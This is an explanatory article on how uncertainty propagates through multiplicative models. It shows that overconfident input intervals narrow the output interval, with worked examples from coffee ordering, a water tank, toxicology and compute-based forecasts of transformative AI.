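# How too-narrow input intervals narrow the output of multiplicative models

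## Multiplicative models and what their intervals claim

A multiplicative model calculates its answer by multiplying or dividing several inputs, some of which may be raised to a power. People build such models when they cannot measure the answer directly but can roughly estimate each input. Because the inputs are uncertain, a careful modeller states a range for each one and uses these to calculate a range for the result. That range is only as reliable as the input ranges, and the ranges people state from judgement are usually too narrow.

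Suppose a buyer has to order coffee for an office building that hasn't opened yet. The grams of ground coffee used per day equal the number of coffee drinkers times the cups each drinks per day times the grams in a cup. For each input, the buyer writes down a 90% interval, a range that the buyer thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Input | 90% interval | Middle guess |
|---|---|---|
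| Coffee drinkers | 20 to 80 | 40 |
| Cups per drinker per day | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| Grams of coffee per cup | 5 to 20 | 10 |

Multiplying the middle guesses gives 800 grams a day. How wide should the 90% interval around that figure be?

If the inputs are independent, the correct interval runs from about 240 to 2,700 grams, a width ratio (upper end divided by lower end) of 11. The rule for adding variances gives this interval, as does a simulation of the kind described below. Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together gives 100 to 6,400 grams, a width ratio of 64. This range is far too wide and would contain the true value more than 99% of the time. The true figure can be as low as 100 grams only if all three guesses are badly off in the same direction, which is rare. Keeping the width ratio of a single input, which is 4, gives 400 to 1,600 grams. That range is too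 narrow and would contain the true value only about two times in three.

### Hit rate and calibration

A buyer who gives 20 to 80 as a 90% interval for the number of coffee drinkers is giving the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves a 5% chance that the true number is below 20 and a 5% chance that it is above 80. People often make looser statements of this sort. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) gives the examples of an arrival "between 5:00 and 5:30" and a stranger's age of 35 to 40.

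Suppose the office opens and 95 people drink coffee. This one miss doesn't show whether the interval was a bad one, because even a person whose 90% intervals are exactly right misses with one in ten of them. A set of intervals can be judged by its hit rate, which is the share of them that contain the true value. A person is calibrated if the hit rate matches the stated confidence, so that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

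McKenzie and colleagues put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals, and told them to expect about four misses. Half of the questions concerned the university and half the technology industry, so each group was the expert on one half. A calibrated person would miss eight or more about 4% of the time by luck alone, if the questions are unrelated. A test of this length therefore can't distinguish a true hit rate of 90% from one of 85%, but it can easily detect errors as large as those in the earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review. Hit rates for 90% intervals in those studies typically fell between 30% and 60%, which would mean 16 to 28 misses on 40 questions.

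Knowing the subject did not help much in their own experiment. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. A hit rate depends on where an interval sits as well as how wide it is, so whether an interval is too narrow depends on how far off its author's midpoints tend to be. An expert with good midpoints can give narrower intervals than a novice without making them too narrow, but the intervals experts give are narrower than that.

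Calibration isn't the only desirable property of an interval, and some of the others, unlike calibration, can be judged from a single case. For example, one estimate of a house's price might be $480,000 to $520,000 and another $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide interval contains the price, but McKenzie and colleagues expect that many people would still prefer the narrow one because it is much more informative. The Winkler score takes both width and accuracy into account. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus a penalty of 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside, and lower scores are better. The narrow interval scores 40,000 plus 20 times 5,000, or 140,000, and the wide one scores 600,000. The wide interval scores better only if the house sells for more than $548,000 or less than $452,000.

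*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to language models, using 500 back-of-the-envelope questions. The 90% intervals from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini contained the true answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals did so 64% of the time. The stated confidence therefore made almost no difference to the hit rate, which is the same mistake that people make. The models tested were small, cheap ones that newer systems have long since overtaken, so the exact figures are poor evidence about current models.

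### Orders of magnitude and the lognormal distribution

One question in that test is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The listed answer is 13, meaning 10 to the power 13. Recording the exponent is natural when the uncertainty is about a quantity's rough size, and products are also easiest to handle on this scale.

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. The coffee drinkers' interval runs from 20, whose logarithm is 1.30, to 80, whose logarithm is 1.90. It is therefore 0.60 orders of magnitude (OOM) wide, where one OOM is a factor of ten. The midpoint of the two logarithms is 1.60, the logarithm of 40, so the middle guess in the table is 40 rather than 50, and the true number could plausibly be half or twice that guess. Multiplying numbers corresponds to adding their logarithms. The logarithms of the middle guesses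 40, 2 and 10 are 1.60, 0.30 and 1.00, which add up to 2.90, the logarithm of 800.

Turning an interval into a distribution requires an assumption about how probability is spread within the interval and beyond its ends. The usual assumption is that the quantity's logarithm follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, which makes the quantity itself lognormal. In any normal distribution, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart. Dividing the interval's width of 0.60 OOM by 3.29 gives 0.18 OOM, the standard deviation of the logarithm, or log spread. A step of 0.18 OOM is a factor of about 1.5, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the number of coffee drinkers is between 26 and 61.

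Engineers who estimate failure rates for spacecraft parts use the same curve. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring describe its width by an "error factor", which is the 95th percentile divided by the median and equals the square root of the width ratio. For the coffee drinkers it is 2. They also warn that widening such a distribution while holding its mean fixed lowers its median. This happens because the mean lies above the median (nearly 44 drinkers against 40) and the gap grows with the spread. With the mean held at 50, raising the error factor from 3 to 9 lowers the median from 40 to about 20. They advise holding the median fixed instead, which leaves the middle of the interval where it was.

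*Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) explains that many independent influences produce a normal distribution if their effects add and a lognormal one if their effects multiply. The University of Texas teaching slides *Lognormal Distribution* prove this by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and then applying the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. With only three or four inputs, the theorem gives little assurance that the product will be close to lognormal. But if the inputs are lognormal and independent, their product is exactly lognormal however few there are. Treating an individual input as lognormal is still an assumption, and sometimes a poor one. For example, a percentage can't exceed 100, but a lognormal distribution has no upper limit.

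### Monte Carlo simulation

Most modellers leave the multiplication of uncertain quantities to a computer. JCGM (2008), a supplement to the international guide on measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, sets out the method, known as Monte Carlo simulation. For the coffee order it goes like this:

1. Choose the number of draws, say a million.
2. Draw a value for each input at random from its distribution. The first draw might be 31 drinkers, 2.6 cups and 9 grams.
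3. Multiply the values, which here gives 725 grams, and keep the result.
4. Repeat until there are a million results, and sort them from smallest to largest.
5. Read off the 50,000th and the 950,000th. They mark the ends of the 90% interval, at about 240 and 2,660 grams.

Drawing each input separately treats the inputs as independent. If they are linked, the modeller has to draw them jointly.

The method handles almost any formula and any mix of distributions, and a result based on a million draws looks authoritative. With 100 draws, the upper end of the coffee interval would typically be off by about 15% from chance alone. With 10,000 the error shrinks to 1.5%, and with a million to 0.15%, or some 4 grams. This is numerical error, the difference between the simulated answer and the exact answer for the same inputs. As JCGM points out, the model and the input distributions completely determine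 the output distribution before any draws are made.

More draws don't correct a bad input. If the buyer wrote 20 to 80 coffee drinkers but should have written 10 to 160, the simulation will still use 20 to 80. A billion draws will only estimate the wrong output interval more precisely than a million did.

### Why forecasts of advanced AI are often products

Several forecasting models estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. The funder Open Philanthropy uses the term to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser 2019, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*). Muehlhauser adds that this is a much larger change than people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

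TAI has no track record to extrapolate, so forecasters use the computation that goes into training AI systems, which they can count. They measure it in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs; Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, Biological Anchors, is the best-known forecast of this type. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford that many. Thel answer depends on the product of three factors: how much money developers will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys and how much capability the algorithms get out of each FLOP. If spending doubles and the algorithms become twice as efficient, the result is as good as four times the computation would have given before. The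 forecast date is the year in which this product reaches the requirement, so it depends on a quotient of uncertain numbers.

Written out, the affordable side is:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The middle factor is called hardware price-performance, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines algorithmic efficiency as performance per FLOP. Effective compute is therefore training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year.

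Recent trends show the multiplication at work. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together that makes 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold yearly growth in the training computation of frontier language models since 2020. In orders of magnitude, 0.54 plus 0.17 is about 0.7. (The match is a little lucky, since the trends cover different years.)

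Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counts better training data along with better algorithms, gives a best guess of tenfold improvement a year and an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the matching 90% interval runs from about 1.3-fold to 79-fold. With computation growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow fiftyfold a year on the best guess, tenfold at the low end of the 80% interval and 250-fold at the high end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that, over ten years, algorithms contributed more than 4 orders of magnitude and computation contributed 7, for a total of more than 11. Spread evenly, 4 orders of magnitude in ten years is about 2.5-fold a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

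The simple product also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which may be false. Epoch AI describes experiments from the same paper in which a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains grow with scale like this, the efficiency factor depends partly on the computation factor, and separate intervals for the two leave out this dependence.

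Current models still use effective compute. In February 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published a deliberately simple one in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, and tested it by varying one parameter at a time while sampling the others from distributions. The two key uncertainties METR identifies are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI can automate. Nobody can look up either quantity, so the ranges for them depend heavily on judgement.

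Judgement of this kind tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. Britton and colleagues write that when analysts ask experts for the 5th and 95th percentiles of an uncertain quantity, the answers are likely to lie closer to the 25th and 75th. Such a range would contain the truth about half the time. A forecast that multiplies four or five of these ranges together may have correct arithmetic and still report an interval that is far too narrow. If each input interval is somewhat too narrow, how much too narrow is the output interval?

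## Calculating an output interval from input intervals

The rule that turns input intervals into an output interval determines how an error in the inputs affects the output. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) sets out the formulae for inputs that are independent and roughly lognormal. It was written for risk assessors, who usually ran Monte Carlo simulations for this purpose, and notes that a desk calculator is enough.

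The coffee order has no powers or divisions in it, so a different example is better for showing the whole procedure. Suppose a village's well fails, and someone has to estimate how many days the water in the village's round tank will last:

days = π/4 × diameter² × depth ÷ daily use

The estimator can see the tank only from the road, and gives 90% intervals of 4 to 8 metres for the diameter, 2 to 5 metres for the water depth and 3 to 30 cubic metres for daily use.

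1. **Write the model as a sum of logarithms.** Products become sums, quotients become differences and powers become multipliers: log(days) = log(π/4) + 2 log(diameter) + log(depth) − log(daily use).
2. **Turn each 90% interval into a log spread.** Divide the upper end by the lower end, take the base-10 logarithm, and divide by 3.29. For the diameter, log₁₀(8/4) is 0.301, which gives a log spread of 0.092 OOM.
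3. **Multiply each log spread by the power to which its input is raised.** The diameter is squared, so its 0.092 becomes 0.183. Daily use is a divisor, so its power is −1.
4. **Square these numbers, add them up and take the square root.** The result is the log spread of the output.
5. **Convert back to an interval.** Multiply the output's log spread by 3.29 to get the width of its 90% interval in OOM, and raise 10 to that number to get the width ratio. Then divide and multiply the middle estimate by the square root of the width ratio.

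| Input | Width ratio | Log spread | Power | Spread × power | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 2 | 0.092 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.0335 |
| Depth | 2.5 | 0.121 | 1 | 0.121 | 0.0146 |
| Daily use | 10 | 0.304 | −1 | −0.304 | 0.0924 |

The squares add up to 0.1405, whose square root is 0.375. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 1.23 OOM, or a width ratio of 17. The middle of each input interval on the logarithmic scale is the square root of the product of its ends, which gives 5.7 metres, 3.2 metres and 9.5 cubic metres. The middle of the output interval is then 8.4 days. Dividing and multiplying this by the square root of 17, about 4.1, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 35 days. The constant π/4 shifts the middle but doesn't affect the width, because its value is known exactly.

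Step 3 is easy to forget. Without it the width ratio would come out at 13. It would also be wrong to treat diameter² as two separate inputs, each with a log spread of 0.092. An estimator who has the diameter 20% too high has it 20% too high both times, so the two errors can't offset each other. (The step assumes that the power itself is known. An uncertain exponent needs different treatment.)

The last column of the table shows that daily use accounts for 66% of the uncertainty, the diameter for 24% and the depth for 10%. *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) recommended analytical methods partly because they give each factor's contribution, which is cumbersome to get from a simulation. This breakdown is useful for deciding what to measure. Learning the exact depth of the water would only reduce the output's width ratio from 17 to 15.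 Halving the width of the daily-use interval in OOM, to roughly 5.3 to 17 cubic metres, would reduce the ratio to about 7.5.

### Choosing the right divisor

The 3.29 in step 2 is for 90% intervals only. Other ranges span a different number of standard deviations, so they need other divisors.

| Stated range | Percentiles | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25th to 75th | 1.35 |
| 80% | 10th to 90th | 2.56 |
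| 90% | 5th to 95th | 3.29 |
| 95% | 2.5th to 97.5th | 3.92 |

Forecasters commonly give both 80% and 90% ranges, and they are easy to confuse. Dividing an 80% range by 3.29 makes the log spread 22% too small, and dividing a 90% range by 2.56 makes it 28% too large. These errors can change the output interval substantially because its width ratio grows exponentially with the log spread. If the tank estimator's three ranges were really 80% ranges, the correct 90% interval for the output would run from 1.4 to 52 days, a width ratio of 38 instead of 17.

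Confusing natural and base-10 logarithms causes a larger error. Britton and colleagues give their error factor as exp(1.645σ), where σ is the log spread in natural logarithms, so a log spread in OOM must first be multiplied by 2.303. For the coffee drinkers, 0.183 OOM is 0.42 in natural logarithms, which gives the correct error factor of 2. Entering 0.183 directly would give 1.35 and narrow the interval from 20–80 drinkers to about 30–54.

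Some sources give a median and one high percentile instead of a range. The log spread is then the logarithm of the ratio of the high percentile to the median, divided by the number of standard deviations between them, which is 1.28 for the 90th percentile and 1.645 for the 95th.

### Why the squares add

The square of a standard deviation is called the variance, and step 4 relies on the fact that the variances of independent quantities add. To see why, let d₁ be the amount by which the logarithm of the first input differs from its average, and d₂ the same for the second input. The logarithm of the product then differs from its own average by d₁ + d₂. The variance is the average of the squared difference, and

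(d₁ + d₂)² = d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂

The average of d₁² over all the values the inputs could take is the variance of the first logarithm, and the average of d₂² is the variance of the second. If the inputs are independent, a high d₁ is no more likely to come with a high d₂ than with a low one, so the positive and negative values of d₁d₂ cancel out and the last term averages zero. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the two variances. The same argument extends to any number of independent inputs.

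Raising an input to the power p multiplies its logarithm by p. Deviations in the logarithm are therefore also multiplied by p, and its variance by p². Dividing by an input is the same as multiplying by that input raised to the power −1, and (−1)² is 1, so dividing by an uncertain number adds as much uncertainty as multiplying by it.

Log variances add for any independent positive inputs, provided the variances are finite. The lognormal assumption is used only in step 2, which converts intervals to spreads, and step 5, which converts a spread back to an interval. Independence, however, is essential. If the inputs tend to be too high together, the last term is positive, and both the formula and an ordinary simulation give an interval that is too narrow. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) criticizes simulations run without information on correlations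 for this reason.

The log spread of a product is the square root of the sum of its inputs' squared log spreads. Braband and Schäbe (2015), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition*, worked through a case with two factors, whose log spreads of 0.268 and 0.294 (in natural logarithms) combined to 0.397. Adding them directly would have given 0.562. If one input's log spread is much larger than the others, it accounts for nearly all of the sum of squares, so an output is often only slightly more uncertain than its most uncertain input. For example, inputs with width ratios of 2, 2 and 100 give a product with a width ratio of 111.

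### The shortcut for width ratios

If all the inputs have 90% intervals and the output is to have one too, step 2 divides by 3.29 and step 5 multiplies by it again. The two cancel, and the calculation can use width ratios directly. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, gives the rule in this form. With r₁, r₂ and so on for the width ratios of the inputs and R for that of the output:

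log R = √[(log r₁)² + (log r₂)² + …]

An input raised to a power has its logarithm multiplied by that power first, as before. If n inputs all have the same width ratio r, this becomes

R = r^√n

The three coffee inputs each had a width ratio of 4, so the output's width ratio is 4 to the power √3, or about 11, which matches the simulation. In Grilo's example, three inputs each have a width ratio of 100. Their product has a width ratio of about 2,900, whereas multiplying the three ratios together would give 1,000,000.

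The shortcut works for any pair of percentiles, so 80% intervals for the inputs give an 80% interval for the output. If all the inputs have the same kind of interval, confusing 80% and 90% intervals doesn't affect the arithmetic, as long as the output is labeled correctly. A calculation that mixes the two kinds has to use log spreads.

The rule can also be used in reverse to find how precise the inputs must be for the output to be useful. Braband and Schäbe, who work on industrial safety, needed this because their field sorts the tolerable rates of dangerous failures into levels that each span a factor of ten. For the result to have a width ratio of 10, two equally uncertain inputs can each have a width ratio of at most 5.1, three inputs 3.8 and four inputs 3.2. The last figure is √10, the width that well-constructed schemes in their field already used for input categories. They criticised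 the methods in two widely used standards for apparently putting the inputs on a tenfold scale too. With only two inputs that wide, the result would have a width ratio of 26, too wide to fit into one level.

### Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends

For the coffee order, this method gave a range that was far too wide. For the tank, it gives 0.84 to 84 days, a width ratio of 100 instead of 17. (The low estimate uses the high end of any divisor.) The method adds the log spreads without squaring them first, which would be correct only if the inputs always moved together.

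Risk assessors call the one-sided version of this mistake compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety". An assessor who wants a cautious estimate of a risk sets every input to a cautious value, such as its 95th percentile. The resulting estimate is much more cautious than the 95th percentile of the risk. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) treats products of lognormal inputs analytically and notes that the size of the effect depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen.

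Suppose a model multiplies four independent lognormal inputs, each with log standard deviation s. On the log scale, the 95th percentile of each input is 1.645s above its median, so multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives an estimate 6.58s above the product's median. The product's log standard deviation is only √4 × s, or 2s, so the estimate is 3.29 standard deviations above the median, at the 99.95th percentile. An assessor who meant to leave a 1-in-20 chance that the true risk is higher has left a chance of about 1 in 2,000.

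The chance that the product reaches the level given by multiplying the four inputs' 95th percentiles is higher than 1 in 160,000. That figure (0.05⁴) is the probability that all four inputs exceed their 95th percentiles, but the product can also reach that level if, for example, two inputs are extremely high and the other two are ordinary.

The following table gives the results for different numbers of inputs, each with a width ratio of 10.

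| Inputs | Correct width ratio | Width ratio from multiplying the ends | Percentile reached by the high ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95th |
| 2 | 26 | 100 | 99th |
| 3 | 54 | 1,000 | 99.8th |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 99.95th |
| 6 | 280 | 1,000,000 | 99.997th |

If every input had a width ratio of 1.2, the percentiles in the last column would be the same, but the mistake would hardly matter. With four such inputs, the product of the high ends is only 1.2 times the correct upper end, compared with ten times for width ratios of 10. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994, *Risk Analysis*) compared these two measures, the percentile reached and the ratio to the correct value, and found that conservatism compounds dramatically in some cases and much less in others. It compounds less when one input is much wider than the others. With width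 ratios of 2, 2 and 100, the product of the three high ends reaches only the 98th percentile.

Much of this literature comes from toxicology, where assessors estimate a safe dose for humans by dividing a dose from an animal study by several factors. The traditional combined factor is 100. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, it dates from the 1950s, and toxicologists later interpreted it as 10 for the difference between animals and humans times 10 for differences among humans. An early probabilistic proposal treated a factor of 10 as the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with a median of about 3. If both factors follow that distribution and are independent, 100 is the 99th percentile of their product, and a factor of 51 would be enough for 95% confidence.

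Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues (2023) applied the squaring rule to perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent that impairs visual memory, in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*. They divided an exposure of 4.3 parts per million, taken from a study of dry-cleaning workers, by three uncertain factors with medians of 10, 1/3 and 9.7. This gives a middle estimate of 0.13 parts per million for the concentration at which 1% of people would be affected. The 95th percentiles of the factors were 3, 4.7 and 4.3 times their medians. Combining these ratios with the squaring rule gives 11, so the 95%-confidence value is about 0.01 parts per million. Multiplying the three ratios instead would give 61, and a limit more than five times stricter.

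All of this assumes that the high ends are 95th percentiles. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* notes that the charge of excessive caution depends on each factor being a worst case. If experts' "95th percentiles" are closer to 75th percentiles, as Britton and colleagues think likely, multiplying four equally uncertain high ends gives only the 91st percentile of the product. A modeller who multiplies high ends that are too low might therefore get a reasonable upper bound by accident, but one who corrects only the multiplication will get a bound that is too low.

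Multiplying the ends is the correct calculation for a simple product if the ends are absolute limits and the user needs absolute limits for the output. Sampling is not, because random draws rarely hit several extremes at once. *Avoiding Two Common Pitfalls in Uncertainty Propagation* (Faes, Sofi and Valdebenito, 2025) found that engineers who treat such intervals as uniform distributions and sample from them can dramatically underestimate the worst case. Multiplying the ends also works as a quick screen. The *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (WHO/IPCS, 2017), from the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme, includes it as the simplest of three options and describes the result only as a "greater than 90%" interval. If people's exposure to a chemical is far below the low end of that interval, a more precise calculation may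 be unnecessary.

### When to run a simulation instead

The second option in the WHO/IPCS guidance is the squaring rule, which the guidance implements in a spreadsheet called APROBA. The guidance compares the spreadsheet's results with those of full Monte Carlo simulations, the third option. In the standard scenarios, the ends of the 90% interval differed by no more than 30%, and over a wider range of cases the ratio of the approximate to the simulated value was between 0.67 and 1.01. Errors of this size are acceptable for most purposes when the interval spans a factor of 10 or 100. APROBA is still in use. The *APROBA PLUS manual 2.0* (2025), from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, describes an extended version that plots the uncertainty about a safe dose against the uncertainty about exposure.

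The EFSA document includes a similar comparison for small children who eat chocolate contaminated with the chemical melamine. Worst-case exposure is the product of three inputs divided by the child's body weight. The squaring rule gives an output log spread of 0.070 OOM around a median of 10.7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and so a 95% interval of 7.8 to 14.7. The simulation gave 7.7 to 14.8. However, these inputs were much less uncertain than those in a typical forecast. The approximation would also give values that are much too high in the extreme upper tail, and EFSA's scientists warn that there is no easy way to tell in advance how accurate it will be.

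Three features of a model should make one suspicious of the shortcut.

The squaring rule applies to multiplication and division, but not to sums within the model. Suppose the coffee buyer supplies two similar offices, each needing 800 grams a day with a width ratio of 11, and the two estimates are independent. Applying the rule to the total would give a width ratio of 30. The correct ratio is about 6, less than for either office alone, because an overestimate for one office can offset an underestimate for the other. A sum of lognormal quantities isn't lognormal and has no simple formula. Keelin, Chrisman and Savage cite many attempts since 1960 to approximate it with another lognormal, but simulating the model is easier than choosing among them.

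Some inputs have hard limits that a lognormal distribution can exceed. If a modeller gives 40% to 95% as the 90% interval for the share of staff who drink coffee, the matching lognormal distribution has a 3% chance of a share above 100%. An input this narrow adds little to the output's spread, so the error is usually harmless. It matters more when the limited input is one of the most uncertain ones. A simulation can use a distribution that stops at the limit. Switching to a normal distribution wouldn't help, and it creates a new problem for quantities that must be positive. If daily water use has a normal distribution with its 5th and 95th percentiles at 3 and 30 cubic metres, about one draw in 45 gives negative use, and so a tank that lasts a negative number of days. Faes and colleagues show that when a quantity with such a distribution is a divisor, the mean and variance of the result don't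 exist.

**Strongly skewed inputs.** The median of a lognormal interval is the square root of the product of its ends, so it is worth asking for a median with each interval to check whether a lognormal fits. Epoch AI's range for yearly algorithmic progress fits, since its ends are 2 and 50 and its best guess is 10, the square root of 100. An interval from 1 to 100 with a median of 50 fits badly, because the lognormal median would be 10. For inputs like this, WHO/IPCS chose to match the 5th and 95th percentiles and accept an error in the middle, because the aim was to get the overall interval right. Skewness in one of many similar inputs tends to have little effect on the shape of the product, but if the skewed input dominates, the output will have much the same shape as that input. A quantity that might be exactly zero can't go through the procedure, because zero has no logarithm.

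## How too-narrow inputs narrow the output as factors are added

If the inputs are independent and a modeller has made all their intervals too narrow, the squaring rule also gives how much too narrow the output interval will be. The calculation uses a widening factor, k, which is the log spread an interval should have had divided by the log spread the modeller gave it.

Each quantity has only one true value, so "the log spread an interval should have had" is only meaningful for a set of estimates, such as the last hundred intervals someone stated. Each interval's scaled error is the distance on the log scale from its middle to the true value, divided by its log spread. For a calibrated person, these scaled errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the person's errors are typically 1.5 times as large as the intervals implied, and k is 1.5.

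### From a hit rate to a widening factor

Few people record their scaled errors, but researchers have measured many hit rates. Converting a hit rate into k requires assuming that the errors are normally distributed on the log scale and average zero.

The ends of a 90% interval are 1.645 stated log spreads from its middle. Suppose that someone's 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time. The central 70% of a normal distribution reaches 1.036 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the same distance must be 1.645 stated log spreads and 1.036 correct ones. The correct log spread is therefore 1.645 ÷ 1.036, or 1.59, times the stated one. In general,

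k = z(stated confidence) ÷ z(hit rate)

where z(c) is the number of standard deviations on each side of the mean that take in a share c of a normal distribution. It is half the divisor that converts a range of that confidence into a log spread, so for 80% intervals the top of the fraction is 1.28.

| Hit rate of stated 90% intervals | k | What "20 to 80 coffee drinkers" should have been |
|---|---|---|
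| 90% | 1 | 20 to 80 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 16 to 97 |
| 70% | 1.59 | 13 to 120 |
| 60% | 1.95 | 10 to 155 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 7 to 217 |

The hit rates of 30% to 60% in the older studies that McKenzie and colleagues reviewed would correspond to a k between about 2 and 4.3. Newer measurements of people forecasting in their own field give somewhat lower values. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. On average, an expert's intervals contained 1.82 of the four outcomes, which is a hit rate of 46% and gives a k of about 1.9. But all four questions concerned the same pandemic, so one wrong idea about its course could have made several of an expert's intervals miss.

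In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found that executives' 80% intervals for stock market returns contained the actual return only 36% of the time, which gives a k of 2.7. The study's more than 13,300 forecasts covered the same ten years of returns, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

Economists understate their uncertainty less. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares forecasters' squared errors with the variance of the distributions they stated for US growth and inflation between 1982 and 2022. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance. The square root of that ratio is k, so k was between 1.4 and 2. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, which means the stated distributions were too wide. These averages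 are imprecise, and for inflation the data never rule out a ratio of 1.

The formula assumes that errors are centred. If a person's intervals had the right spread but their middles were all two log spreads too high, the hit rate would be 36%, and applying the formula would wrongly attribute the misses to narrowness. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 online participants about the lifespans, brain weights and other properties of animals. The participants' 90% intervals contained the truth only 30% to 35% of the time. The formula gives a k of around 4 for those rates, but most of the misses were on the same side, so some of the shortfall must come from bias. Bias is less of a concern for the executives, because Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, found that chief financial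 officers' return forecasts were unbiased even though their intervals were far too narrow.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by experts in many fields. The true values clustered at both extremes of the experts' distributions, as they do when distributions are too narrow, though a mixture of forecasts biased in opposite directions would look similar. They describe overconfidence as common among experts and underconfidence as relatively rare.

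A k of 1.5, which corresponds to a hit rate of 73%, therefore looks like a mild assumption for intervals based on judgement. The examples below use this value.

The value of k can depend on the confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's hit rate of 63% for 90% intervals implies a k of 1.8, but its hit rate of 64% for 99% intervals implies a k of 2.8. Someone who has measured k on 90% intervals can't safely use it to correct 99% intervals.

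### How the missing width grows

Suppose every input's log spread must be widened by the same factor k. An input with stated log spread s, raised to the power p, contributes p²s² to the stated sum of squares, but it should contribute p²(ks)², which is k² times as much. Since this is true of every term, the correct sum is k² times the stated sum. The output's log spread is the square root of that sum, so it must also be widened by k, however many inputs the model has.

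It would be easy to conclude that nothing compounds. But a log spread is an exponent, and multiplying an exponent by 1.5 raises the width ratio to the power 1.5. If n inputs each have a stated width ratio of r, the stated width ratio of the output is r^√n and the correct one is r^(k√n). Dividing the second by the first gives the factor by which the output interval is too narrow:

missing width = r^(√n × (k − 1))

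For inputs with a stated width ratio of 10 and a k of 1.5, this gives:

| Inputs | Stated width ratio of output | Correct width ratio | Too narrow by a factor of | Hit rate of output interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 | 73% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 73% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32 | 73% |
| 16 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 73% |

The missing width is half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) for one input, one order for four inputs, and two for sixteen. Quadrupling the number of factors therefore doubles the missing orders of magnitude. If all the errors were perfectly correlated, the missing width would instead be 3.2 multiplied by itself once per input, or a factor of about 100 for four inputs and 100 million for sixteen.

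The result is sensitive to k. With four inputs, the output interval is too narrow by a factor of 3.7 when k is 1.28 (a hit rate of 80%) and by a factor of 100 when k is 2 (a hit rate of 59%).

If R is the stated width ratio of the output, the formula simplifies to

missing width = R^(k − 1)

This version is more convenient because it needs only the model's stated interval and works for any mixture of inputs and powers, as long as they share the same k. For the village water tank, the stated interval was 2 to 35 days, a width ratio of 17. With a k of 1.5, the missing factor is √17, or 4.1, so the correct width ratio is 71 and the correct interval is 1 to 71 days.

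The simpler formula also shows that extra factors increase the error only by widening the output. Sixteen inputs with a width ratio of 1.78 each give an output with a width ratio of 10. If all sixteen are understated by a k of 1.5, the output's width ratio is too small by a factor of 3.2, the same as for a single input with a width ratio of 10 and the same k. If the coffee buyer replaced the number of coffee drinkers with the number of staff times the share who drink coffee, and the two new intervals combined to give the old width ratio of 4 and needed the same k, the output interval would be no worse than before.

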